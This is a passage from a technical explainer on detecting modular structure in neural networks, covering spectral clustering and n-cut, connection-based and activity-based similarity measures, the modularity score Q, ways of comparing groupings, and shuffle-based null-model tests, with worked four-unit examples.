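Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, and there are about 10²⁷⁷ ways to divide the digit classifier's 922 nodes into two groups. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which replaces the search with a standard linear algebra problem. It has three steps.

1. Build the normalised Laplacian. Let A be the table of edge values and D a table with the units' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised Laplacian is D⁻¹(D − A), which means subtracting A from D and dividing each row by that unit's degree. In the four-unit example, each row has 1 on the diagonal, −0.75 for the strongly connected neighbour, −0.25 for the weakly connected one and 0 for the other unit in the same layer.

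2. Find the first k eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per unit that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, and "first" means the smallest eigenvalues. The very first has an eigenvalue of 0 and gives every unit the same number, so it separates nothing. In the example, the second gives 1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, with an eigenvalue of 0.5.

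3. Cluster the units with k-means. Each unit now has k numbers, one from each eigenvector, which serve as its coordinates. The k-means algorithm places k centres, assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats until nothing changes. Here a and c share one position, b and d share another, and the algorithm returns {a, c} and {b, d}.

The example has two more eigenvectors. One separates {a, d} from {b, c} and has an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the other separates the layers and has an eigenvalue of 2. All three eigenvalues equal the n-cuts in the table. To see why, give each unit i a number fᵢ that depends only on its group. With suitable values for the two groups (here 1 and −1), the n-cut of the split is

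Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢfᵢ²,

where the upper sum runs over edges, wᵢⱼ is the value of an edge and dᵢ is a unit's degree. Strong edges between units with different numbers make the ratio large. The second eigenvector makes this ratio as small as possible, among lists whose degree-weighted sum is zero.

A split into two groups uses only two different numbers, one for each group, but an eigenvector can contain any numbers. In the four-unit example, the eigenvectors contain only two different numbers, so the method is exact. In a trained network, the numbers usually vary from unit to unit, so k-means has to round them to form groups, and the result may not be the best split.

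Spectral clustering can produce a cut that is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Von Luxburg illustrates this for the variant that measures a group's size by its number of nodes, using a graph shaped like a ladder with no rungs along half its length. If the ladder has 400 nodes, the best cut goes across the two rails and severs 2 edges. The algorithm instead separates one rail from the other and severs 100 edges, so its score is 50 times worse. She attributes the method's popularity mainly to its simplicity, not to the quality of its solutions.

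The n-cut that Filan and colleagues report for a network is that of the split this algorithm found. A better split may exist, so a high n-cut is weaker evidence against structure than a low one is for it. K-means also starts from random positions, so its results can vary between runs. The researchers used the best of 10 starts for most networks but needed 100 for large ones trained on ImageNet, where the clustering was less stable.

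### Units with similar connections

A low n-cut requires strong edges within a group. The method of Watanabe and colleagues, which groups a layer's units by similar connections, has no such requirement. They first choose a threshold and treat every weight at least that large as a connection and every smaller one as absent. Each group c then has three sets of parameters: its share of the layer, πc; the probability τc,i that a connection into the group comes from unit i in the layer before; and the probability τ′c,j that a connection out of it goes to unit j in the layer after. The probability that a unit belongs to group c is proportional to

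πc × Π τc,i × Π τ′c,j,

where the products run over the units that connect to it on either side.

Neither the memberships nor the parameters are known, so the method alternates between estimating each. It starts with random parameters, calculates each unit's memberships, re-estimates the parameters from those memberships, and repeats the last two steps 200 times. The researchers ran the procedure ten times per layer and kept the result that fitted the connections best. They then drew a single connection between two groups in neighbouring layers if enough of their units were connected, which gave a small diagram of the whole network.

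The threshold can determine how units are grouped. In the four-unit example, a threshold of 2 leaves only the connections from a to c and from b to d, so a and b share no connected units. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all four connections, so a and b connect to the same units and their connections give no basis for separating them.

To test the method, the researchers generated data from three separate random networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. They merged the data and trained one network on it, with 45 units per layer and an L1 penalty. The method divided the trained network into the three original parts. The follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, reports the same result for three networks with two hidden layers each.

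The researchers then made the problem harder by adding connections between the three source networks, one pair of groups at a time. The method still separated the units almost correctly with up to seven of the 12 possible links added. With eight or more, groups in the same layer shared so many connections that their profiles became too similar to tell apart.

They also found that trained networks with a higher modularity score Q, which they calculated from how many neighbours each pair of units shares, tended to make smaller errors on new data. The correlation between Q and error was as strong as −0.61 in some settings. But the data in these experiments came from three separate sources, so any connection the network made between them was a mistake. When the researchers made the inputs strongly dependent on one another, the correlation disappeared. It was also close to zero (−0.028) across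 300 networks trained on statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities. A high Q therefore seems to indicate good training only when the task consists of separate parts.

### Pruning before clustering

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, asked whether the groups in a network match the parts of its task. Their first task had four binary inputs and four binary outputs, and it split into two parts. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs depended only on the last two inputs. They trained networks of nine sizes until all were perfectly accurate. For each input-output pair, they then multiplied the absolute weights along each path between the two and added up the products.

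Paths within each part were significantly stronger than paths between parts in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, even though the deeper networks also gave the right answers. Since the correct outputs do not depend on the irrelevant inputs, the signals along the paths between parts must largely cancel out or stop at units that are switched off, and absolute weights do not capture either effect.

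Patil and colleagues therefore prune a network before they cluster it. They estimate how much the loss would change if each hidden unit were set to zero, remove the units with the lowest estimates, and retrain. They repeat this while the network keeps its original accuracy, halving the number of units they remove whenever accuracy drops. Then they do the same with individual connections, starting with the smallest weights. The order matters because when they removed only connections, many more units survived than the task needed, and the network did not concentrate a shared sub-task in a few of them.

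The algorithm clusters the remaining units one layer at a time. Each unit gets a list of 0s and 1s that records which units in later layers it can still reach. The algorithm starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose lists are most alike. Finally, it joins groups in neighbouring layers if most of the connections leaving the first group go to the second and most of those entering the second come from the first.

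#### Recovery of known sub-tasks

The main tests used logical functions with a known structure. Some had sub-tasks with separate inputs, some had an intermediate result that several outputs shared, some had both, and one had no sub-tasks. For each function, the researchers trained 36 networks, combining three widths, three depths and four random starts. The sub-tasks were recovered reliably when the network had more layers than the function had levels. Recovery got worse as two sub-tasks shared more of their inputs, and better as more outputs used the same sub-task.

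They also built two tasks from handwritten digits. In the first, the network receives two digits side by side and classifies both. The method found two completely separable groups in 33 of 36 networks. When groups are completely separable, the weights are enough to determine their function, because a group with no path to the second digit's scores cannot contribute to them.

In the second task, networks compute three logical functions of two digits from 0 to 7, each written as three binary digits. The method usually found the three groups of units nearest the outputs. It also found the two groups that process the separate digits, but only in deeper networks. It rarely separated the units in the middle layers correctly at any depth, and usually put them in one group. The researchers suspect that the networks were still too shallow, although the networks reached 98% accuracy.

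The results on logical functions are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose their settings using the same four functions on which they first validated the method. Those settings made a large difference. For a shared sub-task in networks with two hidden layers and one batch size, the method succeeded from all four random starts at the highest learning rate and from none at a rate ten times lower. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a function can have more than one valid decomposition, and many of the "failed" networks had found another one that needed a few more connections.

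#### Where the score broke down

Patil and colleagues choose the number of groups in a layer using a version of Q based on distances between units instead of similarities, so the lowest value is best. This method works unless all the units belong in one group or each belongs in its own.

Choosing the lowest score favours putting each unit in its own group. A unit's distance from itself is zero, so this grouping has no distance within groups, and its score is zero or negative whatever the connections are. Putting all units in one group always scores 0, because all the observed and expected distance lies within that group. In one example, four inputs all fed the same sub-task and should have formed one group, but the score was lowest when each input was its own group. In a densely connected network, every possible number of groups scored 0.

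The researchers added a second test for these cases. If two units can reach o₁ and o₂ of the g later units, respectively, they would share about o₁ × o₂ / g of them by chance, and the test separates the two units if they share fewer. But a layer whose units all belong together can look very much like one whose units are all independent, and sometimes the test supports both answers. The researchers then choose the one with stronger statistical support.

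The groups found after pruning also belong to a changed network, which has far fewer units and connections than the original and has been retrained many times. This suits Patil and colleagues, who want to discover the structure of the task. It is less useful for understanding how an existing network works, because the groups may not have been there before the pruning.

### Strong connections to inactive units

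The main objection to grouping units by weight is that a large weight onto a rarely active unit has little effect. Suppose the activations of a and b never exceed 1, and c has a bias of −5. The input to c is then at most 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so c always outputs zero, and a and b affect the rest of the network only through d. The graph has not changed, so the best split still puts a with c.

Most cases are less extreme. If a unit is active on 1% of images, with an activation of 1, an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 0.03 on average. A weight of 0.3 from a unit that always has an activation of 1 contributes ten times as much. But on the images where the first unit is active, it contributes ten times as much as the second, and those may be the images where its contribution matters. Multiplying each weight by the unit's average activation would avoid overstating the first unit's average contribution,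 but would understate its contribution on those images.

The usual defence of using weights is that any measure based on activity depends on the choice of inputs. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* presents the ability to analyse weights without choosing a dataset as an advantage. This matters most when nobody knows what inputs the network will receive, since a unit that is inactive on the test images may be active on others. But it doesn't help with unit c in the example, which is inactive for every input in the allowed range, or with the paths that cancel out in the networks of Patil and colleagues.

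The weight-based methods also use some data. The correction for batch normalisation uses standard deviations measured on the training images, and Patil and colleagues need data to decide which units to prune. Watanabe and colleagues suggested that using the units' outputs as well as their connections might make the groups more precise.

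## Grouping units by what they respond to and what they affect

Units can also be grouped by their behaviour. Lange and colleagues scored every pair of units in a layer with two upstream measures (how the input drives the units) and two downstream measures (how the units affect the output or the loss). They clustered all the resulting similarity matrices with the same algorithm to check whether the choice of measure changes which units are grouped together.

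A small example shows why it might. Suppose a layer has four units, each of which copies one input and adds its activation to one output:

| Unit | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ | y₁ |
| b | x₁ | y₂ |
| c | x₂ | y₁ |
| d | x₂ | y₂ |

Units a and b always have the same activation, so grouping by response gives {a, b} and {c, d}. Units a and c have the same effect, so grouping by effect gives {a, c} and {b, d}. Both groupings are correct. A researcher who wants to know where the layer holds x₁ needs {a, b}, but would have to switch off a and c to silence y₁.

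### Upstream measures

Let hᵢ(xₖ) be the activation of unit i on image k, out of K images, and let h̄ᵢ be its average over all of them. The absolute covariance of units i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1).

A term of the sum is positive when both units are above their averages or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The score is high if the units rise and fall together, or if one reliably falls as the other rises. In the four-unit layer, a and b covary but a and c do not, if x₁ and x₂ vary independently. If x₁ and x₂ tend to rise together in the dataset, a and c also covary, although they receive different inputs.

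Input sensitivity avoids this by considering small changes to one input at a time. A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. If a unit's derivative with respect to a pixel is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.03. The Jacobian is a table of all these derivatives for one image, with a row for each unit and a column for each pixel. To compare two units, Lange and colleagues multiply their rows entry by entry, add up the products, and average the result over images:

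Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)| / K,

where p runs over the pixels and the derivatives are those at image k. The score is high if the same pixels push both units in the same direction, or consistently in opposite directions. For a and c it is zero whether or not x₁ and x₂ rise together.

In the first hidden layer, a unit's derivatives are its incoming weights when it is active and zero when it isn't. The score for two first-layer units is therefore the absolute value of the dot product of their incoming weights, multiplied by the share of images on which both are active. Strong weights into a unit that is never active add nothing to the score, which partly answers the main objection to grouping by weights alone.

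### Downstream measures

Output sensitivity applies the same idea to the other side of the layer. It uses the derivatives of the network's ten scores, y₁ to y₁₀, with respect to the units:

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| / K,

where o runs over the scores. Two units are similar if small changes to them raise and lower the same scores. In the last hidden layer, the derivatives are simply the outgoing weights, because each score is a weighted sum of the activations. They are the same for every image, so for that layer the measure needs no data at all, and a unit that is never active can score as high as any other.

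The fourth measure uses the loss, L. The second derivative of the loss with respect to two units is the rate at which the effect of one changes as the other's activation changes. It is the small-change version of the interaction I, which compares removing two units together with removing each alone. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives. Researchers usually compute it for a network's weights, but Lange and colleagues compute it for the activations:

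Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K.

The idea comes from Hod Lipson, who proposed that the more the effect of one part of a system depends on elements outside it, the less a function is localised in that part.

The two downstream measures can give different results. Suppose one unit only raises the score for 7 and another only lowers the score for 1, each with an outgoing weight of size 1. Their output sensitivity is zero because they affect different scores. But both shift probability from 1 to 7, so their effects on the loss interact. With cross-entropy loss, the second derivative here is the product of the two probabilities. If the network assigns an image a 90% probability of being a 7 and a 10% probability of being a 1, the product is 0.09. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.01. The average over images therefore depends mostly on those the network classifies with the least confidence.

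All four formulas sum over the images before taking the absolute value. If two units push the output in the same direction on half the images and in opposite directions on the other half, the two halves can cancel and give a score of zero.

### What normalising changes

Each measure also has a normalised version,

Ŝᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(Sᵢᵢ × Sⱼⱼ),

which runs from 0 to 1. (A small minimum for the denominator prevents division by zero when a unit never varies.) Normalising the covariance gives the absolute correlation.

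Normalised scores do not depend on a unit's scale, which is arbitrary. A ReLU unit can be scaled up tenfold without changing the network's function, but this multiplies its unnormalised covariance with every other unit by ten and divides its unnormalised output sensitivity with them by ten.

Lange and colleagues had two further reasons to normalise. They wanted to keep a few highly variable units from dominating a layer's score, and the clustering method they used was mainly developed for graphs whose edges all count equally. But they also cite an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that covariance is more meaningful than correlation, because a layer's highest-variance directions affect learning and match differences that people perceive. They kept both the normalised and unnormalised versions, for a total of eight measures.

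### The modularity score Q

The modularity score Q comes from network science. *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) explains that a good division of a network has fewer edges between groups than we would expect by chance. Having few edges between groups isn't enough, because putting every node in one group leaves none.

To apply this to a similarity matrix, Lange and colleagues set each unit's similarity to itself to zero and divide every entry by the total, so that the entries add up to 1. The score of a division into groups is then

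Q = Σₘ (wₘ − aₘ²).

Here wₘ is the share of all similarity that lies between units of group m, and aₘ is the share that involves the group's units, counting a pair as half if only one of its units is in the group. The square, aₘ², is the share expected within the group by chance. Each similarity has two ends, one at each unit. If a group holds half of all the ends, joining ends at random would put both in that group a quarter of the time.

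Suppose a measure gives a similarity of 0.9 to the pairs a–b and c–d and 0.1 to the other four pairs. Every pair appears twice in the matrix, so the similarities within the two pairs add up to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, those across add up to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the total is 4.4. The division into {a, b} and {c, d} has a within share of 3.6/4.4 = 0.818. Each group holds half of the ends, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Q is 0.318. Other divisions score lower:

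| Groups | Within share | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 0.818 | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| {a, b}, {c}, {d} | 0.409 | 0.375 | 0.034 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a}, {b, c, d} | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 0.091 | 0.5 | −0.409 |

If all six pairs are equally similar, the best choice is a single group, which always has a Q of 0. Splitting the units into two pairs keeps 4 of the 12 off-diagonal entries within groups, a share of 0.333, but the expected share is still 0.5, so Q is −0.167. For any number of equally similar units, every split has a Q below 0 because the expected share includes pairings of a unit with itself and the within-group share does not. For 64 units split into two halves, Q is only −0.008, but that still makes a single group the better choice.

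Q can therefore indicate that a layer has no groups, which spectral clustering with a fixed number of groups cannot do. But the highest possible value of Q depends on the number of groups. Two equal groups with no similarity between them score 0.5, and four such groups score 0.75, so a rise in Q may reflect more groups or clearer separation between the same groups.

Lange and colleagues doubt that the chance term suits similarities, because it was designed for graphs in which edges could fall anywhere, whereas correlations constrain one another. If unit a has a correlation of 0.9 with unit b, and b has a correlation of 0.9 with unit c, then a and c must have a correlation of at least 0.62. This constraint partly explains triangles of similar units, so a positive Q alone is weak evidence of groups. An untrained network gives a more realistic baseline.

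### Searching for the best grouping

There are about 10⁶⁵ ways to divide 64 units into groups. Finding the one with the highest Q is too hard to do exactly, as is minimising the n-cut. Lange and colleagues use an approximate two-stage search adapted from Newman.

The spectral stage starts with all the units in one group. It subtracts the chance expectation from each entry of the matrix, so pairs that are more similar than expected get positive numbers and the rest get negative ones. The algorithm then finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and splits the units by the signs of their entries in it. In the worked example, the entries are 1 for a and b and −1 for c and d, which gives the best split. The algorithm tries to split each new group the same way, keeping a split only if it raises Q. Splitting {c, d} would lower Q from 0.318 to 0.034, so the search stops there. When all similarities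 are equal, no eigenvalue is positive, and Newman calls such a network indivisible.

The second stage reassigns one unit at a time. The algorithm picks a unit at random, calculates Q for every group the unit could join, including a new one of its own, and chooses among them at random, strongly favoring those with a high Q. Occasionally it makes a move that lowers Q, which lets it leave a grouping that no single move would improve. It keeps the best grouping it has found. Newman's version moves every unit once, always choosing the best available move instead of drawing at random, then returns to the best grouping found along the way.

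Reassigning units after the spectral stage raised many of the scores, and starting from the spectral grouping gave better results than 1,000 reassignments that started from a single group. The search may still miss the best grouping, and two quite different groupings can have almost the same Q.

Lange and colleagues count the groups by taking the exponential of the entropy of the group sizes. If rₘ is the share of units in group m, the effective number of groups is exp(−Σₘ rₘ log rₘ). Four groups of 16 units count as 4, while one group of 61 and three single units count as 1.27 because nearly all the units are in one group. Layers of 64 units rarely had more than six groups by this count, and training did not change the number much. The researchers attribute this to the MNIST images, but they used no other dataset, so it could also be a property of the method.

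### Comparing two groupings

Group numbers are arbitrary, so we can't compare two groupings by checking whether each unit has the same number in both. The Rand index is instead the share of unit pairs that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. If one grouping is {a, b}, {c, d} and the other is {a, c}, {b, d}, none of the six pairs is together in both and two (a–d and b–c) are apart in both, so the index is 2/6, or about 0.333.

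Unrelated groupings can have a high Rand index, because most pairs are apart in both when there are many groups. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI).

The expected Rand index is the average over all ways of shuffling the units while keeping the group sizes the same. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, unrelated groupings average 0, and groupings that agree less than expected by chance have a negative ARI. In the example, the expected Rand index is 0.556 and the ARI is −0.5.

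Lange and colleagues report a different score, element similarity, which comes from *On comparing clusterings* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2017). Each unit gets its own score, and element similarity is the average. The general formula also covers overlapping and nested groups. When every unit belongs to exactly one group, a unit's score is the number of units that its groups in the two groupings share, including the unit itself, divided by the size of the larger group. In the example, a's groups are {a, b} and {a, c}. They share only a, so a's score is 1/2.

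An element similarity of 0.5 therefore doesn't imply that two groupings half agree. The expected scores for unrelated groupings of 64 units make this clearer:

| Groups in each grouping | Rand index | Adjusted Rand index | Element similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 32 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Four groups of 16 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.29 |

Gates and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because two groupings with the same number and sizes of groups are similar in that way even if the groups have different members. They also show that normalised mutual information, another popular score, is higher for two unrelated groupings when one of them has more groups. The adjusted Rand index is easier to interpret when checking whether two measures put the same units together, because zero means no more agreement than chance.

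Element similarity has the advantage of showing which units are placed differently from one grouping to another. Gates and colleagues clustered 1,797 images of handwritten digits 100 times with k-means and compared the runs. The algorithm grouped some digits, such as 0, consistently, but put some images of 3 and 8 in very different groups from run to run. A researcher could use the same method to find hidden units that have no stable group.

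Lange and colleagues added a test for whether a similarity matrix has several good groupings. They calculate the Q of measure A's best grouping on the similarities from measure B, do the reverse, and average the two values. If the measures disagree only because the search stopped at different, equally good groupings, this average stays high. In the four-unit layer at the start of this section, each measure's own grouping has a Q of 0.5, but transferring it to the other measure gives −0.5.

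### Upstream and downstream groups differ

Lange and colleagues expected all eight measures to give broadly similar groups. They tested this on the 249 digit classifiers that were accurate enough to keep, using images the networks had not trained on. Within each layer of each network, they compared all 28 pairs of groupings, so differences in training could not explain any disagreement.

The upstream measures mostly produced groupings similar to one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Normalising made little difference. The results were similar for networks with 256 units per layer and for networks with five hidden layers instead of two, and the transfer test confirmed the pattern.

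Agreement among downstream measures is less informative than it appears. In a ReLU network, small changes to the activations change the scores proportionally, so the loss Hessian is built from the same derivatives as output sensitivity, weighted by the network's output probabilities. The two measures should therefore produce similar groups whatever the network has learned, and most of their agreement was already present in untrained networks.

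The upstream measures are more independent of each other, and they agreed only in trained networks. Even there, they agreed little when dropout and the weight penalties were weak, and the strong average agreement comes from networks with more dropout or stronger penalties. Correlation and input sensitivity are therefore not interchangeable in a lightly regularised network.

Training slightly narrowed the gap between the families, and a strong L1 penalty produced moderate agreement, though only with the unnormalised downstream measures. The researchers point out that MNIST may have no modular solution, and that the families might agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

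Researchers can also train a network to produce such agreement. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), they trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, to reconstruct two chaotic systems while penalizing the information shared between two groups of neurons. Neurons then correlated strongly within each group and weakly or negatively between groups, with a Q of 0.375. In the example shown, one group had strong weights mainly to one system's output and the other group mainly to the other's. Because the researchers chose the groups in advance and trained them to separate, this result shows that upstream and downstream groups can match, but not that they usually do.

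#### The same split in language models

Later work on language models found a similar difference for single neurons and features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared describing a neuron by the texts that activate it most with describing it by the words it makes more likely. In the paper's example, a feature is active on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. It takes both facts to tell that the feature concerns things like trade wars and bidding wars.

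One study tested descriptions of 2,560 neurons from one model and about 9,600 sparse-autoencoder features from three. To test whether a description captured what a unit responds to, the researchers had a language model write sentences from it and checked whether these activated the unit more than neutral sentences did. To test whether it captured what the unit affects, they amplified the unit while its model generated text, then asked another model to pick out that text using only the description. Descriptions based on inputs generally did better than those based on outputs on the first test and worse on the second, often by a wide margin. Combining both types worked best on the two tests overall.

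In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored the inputs and outputs of features from two Gemma-2 models separately. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the pattern was reversed in the last third. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but almost no output score. Amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Steering the model's writing worked two to three times as well when the researchers discarded features with low output scores.

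These studies didn't cluster anything, so they don't show that groups in language models differ in the same way. But they make it unlikely that the split Lange and colleagues found is peculiar to small digit classifiers. They also suggest that the split depends on depth, since an early feature may have little direct effect on the output and a late one may have little connection to any particular input word.

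### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what the groups are for.

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Finding units that carry the same information | Correlation |
| Finding units that read the same parts of the input | Normalised input sensitivity |
| Choosing units to switch off or amplify together | Normalised output sensitivity |
| Finding units whose effects on performance depend on each other | Normalised loss Hessian |

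Correlation takes the least computation, because it only requires running the network, but the data should resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Input sensitivity is better when inputs are coincidentally correlated in the dataset, as x₁ and x₂ are. It still partly depends on the data, because the data determine which units are active.

An upstream measure is a poor choice for predicting what an intervention will do. Switching off the correlated pair a and b would damage both outputs without silencing either. The loss Hessian requires a task with a loss, so its groups apply to that task and may differ for another task. I would not use it on a network whose predictions are nearly certain for all inputs, because the second derivatives will be close to zero.

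Someone looking for modules should compute at least one measure from each family and report how closely the groupings agree. Units that are grouped together in both groupings are the best candidates, since they respond to similar things and have similar effects. A layer may have no such units. In the four-unit layer, no two units share both an input and an output, so combining the two groupings puts each unit in its own group.

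### What similarity scores miss

Units that do one job together need not be similar. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a signal s from two ReLU units, since |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s). One unit handles positive values and the other handles negative values. They are never active at the same time, so their input sensitivity is zero. If s follows a normal distribution centred on zero, their absolute correlation is 0.47. Their normalised output sensitivity is 1, because both add to the same result. Depending on the measure, a researcher could conclude that the units are unrelated, somewhat related or identical in function.

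Grouping units by similarity can also produce the opposite error, because units that copy each other count as highly similar. Ten units that repeat one signal form a very clear group, but they may do no more than a single unit could. Dropout raises the modularity score Q largely by producing such near-copies.

The three measures based on derivatives describe only small changes. The downstream measures among them therefore give the redundant pair with output min(1, h₁ + h₂) a similarity of zero when both units are at 1.

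Pairwise scores also miss dependence that appears only in larger sets, as with the XOR units. Lange and colleagues defend using pairs by citing a signal-processing result that clustering individual dimensions is often enough to find independent subspaces. But this requires the subspaces to align with the units, which they may not. In recurrent networks with tanh activations, Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks by subspace but not by dividing up whole units.

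Finally, the method puts each unit in exactly one group, so if a unit takes part in two jobs, the grouping records its link to only one of them. The formula for Q allows partial membership, and Lange and colleagues found cases where partial membership gave a higher score, but their experiments used only whole assignments.

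## Checking that the groups are not an accident

Clustering algorithms return groups even for random weights, so researchers compare a network's score with the scores of randomised null models. Each null model keeps some properties of the network and destroys others. If the real network scores better, the properties the null model keeps are not enough to explain the score, but any of the properties it destroys could explain it.

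| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Each layer's set of weights | The sizes of the weights alone |
| Only non-zero weights shuffled | Also which connections exist | The pattern of pruned connections alone |
| Untrained network | Architecture | The architecture alone |
| Network trained on shuffled labels or random images | Architecture and training procedure | The training procedure alone |
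| Chance term in Q | Each unit's total similarity | Some units being similar to all the others |

### What each null model leaves open

The within-layer shuffle is the usual test for groups based on weights. In convolutional networks, each pair of channels is connected by a small grid of weights. Filan and colleagues shuffle which channels each grid connects and leave the grid intact. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) also permutes weight matrices to normalise two other graph measures.

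Shuffling the weights breaks up groups, but it also spreads weight more evenly across units. If a few units hold much of a layer's weight, this alone can change the score. The chance term in Q avoids this problem because it keeps each unit's total weight.

In a heavily pruned network, 90% of the weights may be zero, and the pattern of zeros could produce the groups by itself. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights of some pruned networks, leaving the zeros in place. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning left a pattern of connections that favours groups. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the sizes of the surviving weights also contribute.

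Running the same analysis on an untrained network checks the whole method. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. Some of the network's activity correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted which it was with better than chance accuracy. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the first result. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to rule out.

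Lange and colleagues found agreement between downstream measures, but untrained networks already showed much of it. Without the comparison to untrained networks, the agreement would have looked like a result of training.

Researchers who choose a set of neurons in advance can also compare it with random sets from the same network. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) does this for neurons in language models, with 100 random sets of equal size. The comparison tests whether the chosen neurons are unusual within the network, but not whether the network as a whole has groups.

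### The shuffle test on four units

The four-unit graph has two weights of 3 and two of 1, and its best split has an n-cut of 0.5. There are only six ways to place these weights on the four connections, so we can check them all.

In two arrangements, the weights of 3 connect separate pairs of units (a–c and b–d, or a–d and b–c), and the best n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, both weights of 3 meet at one unit. If that unit is a, the degrees are 6 for a, 2 for b, and 4 each for c and d. Splitting the units into {a, c} and {b, d} cuts one weight of 3 and one of 1, for an n-cut of 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07. No other split into two groups has a lower n-cut.

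The p-value is the probability that a random arrangement scores at least as well as the real one. Here it is 2/6, or 1/3, so the split is no evidence of structure, even though it looks clean. No arrangement of these four weights could give a lower p-value. Larger networks have so many arrangements that researchers have to sample them.

### How many shuffles are enough

With B shuffled copies, the estimated p-value is

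p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + B).

The 1 in the numerator counts the network itself. If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, the network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with its B random copies, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With 50 copies, the p-value can't be below 1/51, or about 0.02, however low the network's n-cut is.

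*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of copies, and that 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But estimates from so few copies are imprecise. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on protein structure that uses the same formula, calculates that a p-value near 0.05 needs about 1,900 copies for a standard error of 0.005. With 50 copies, the standard error is about 0.03. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that with 19, 99 or 999 copies, a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%.

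Testing many networks produces some false alarms. Filan and colleagues tested 80 fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Of these, 47 had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their copies, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overall result is convincing, but with 50 copies each, no single network could pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Passing at the 5% level would take at least 1,599 copies per network.

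A low p-value also doesn't imply a large difference. Two of the ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 copies. ResNet-18's n-cut was 7% below the average of its copies, and ResNet-50's was only 1.4% below. But ResNet-50 was dozens of standard deviations from its copies' average, because the copies hardly varied, while ResNet-18 was only about two. Researchers should report the difference in n-cut as well as the p-value and the number of standard deviations.

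### Training on random images

Training could lower the n-cut just by changing the weights many times, even if the network learned nothing. To test this, Filan and colleagues made images whose pixels had random brightness and gave each a random label from 0 to 9. They ran three experiments, training ten networks without dropout in each. The table compares these networks with their digit classifiers and lists the number of passes through the training data before pruning.

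| Training data | Training accuracy | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 random images, 20 passes | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 random images, 1,000 passes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images, 100 passes | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST digits, 20 passes | 100% | 10.02 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |

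With 60,000 random images, the networks never did better than guessing. Even after 1,000 passes, their n-cuts before pruning were within the range for untrained networks, 10.2 to 10.4. Pruning lowered them to about 9.3, but shuffled copies of the pruned networks had the same n-cuts, so the drop came from the zeros that pruning introduced, not from their arrangement. A researcher who compared the pruned networks only with untrained ones would wrongly conclude that they had developed groups.

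The networks in the third row could memorise their 3,000 labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their copies. Ten more networks trained with dropout averaged only 21% accuracy, and six of them passed the same test. Filan and colleagues conclude that groups are a by-product of learning or memorisation, not of training itself.

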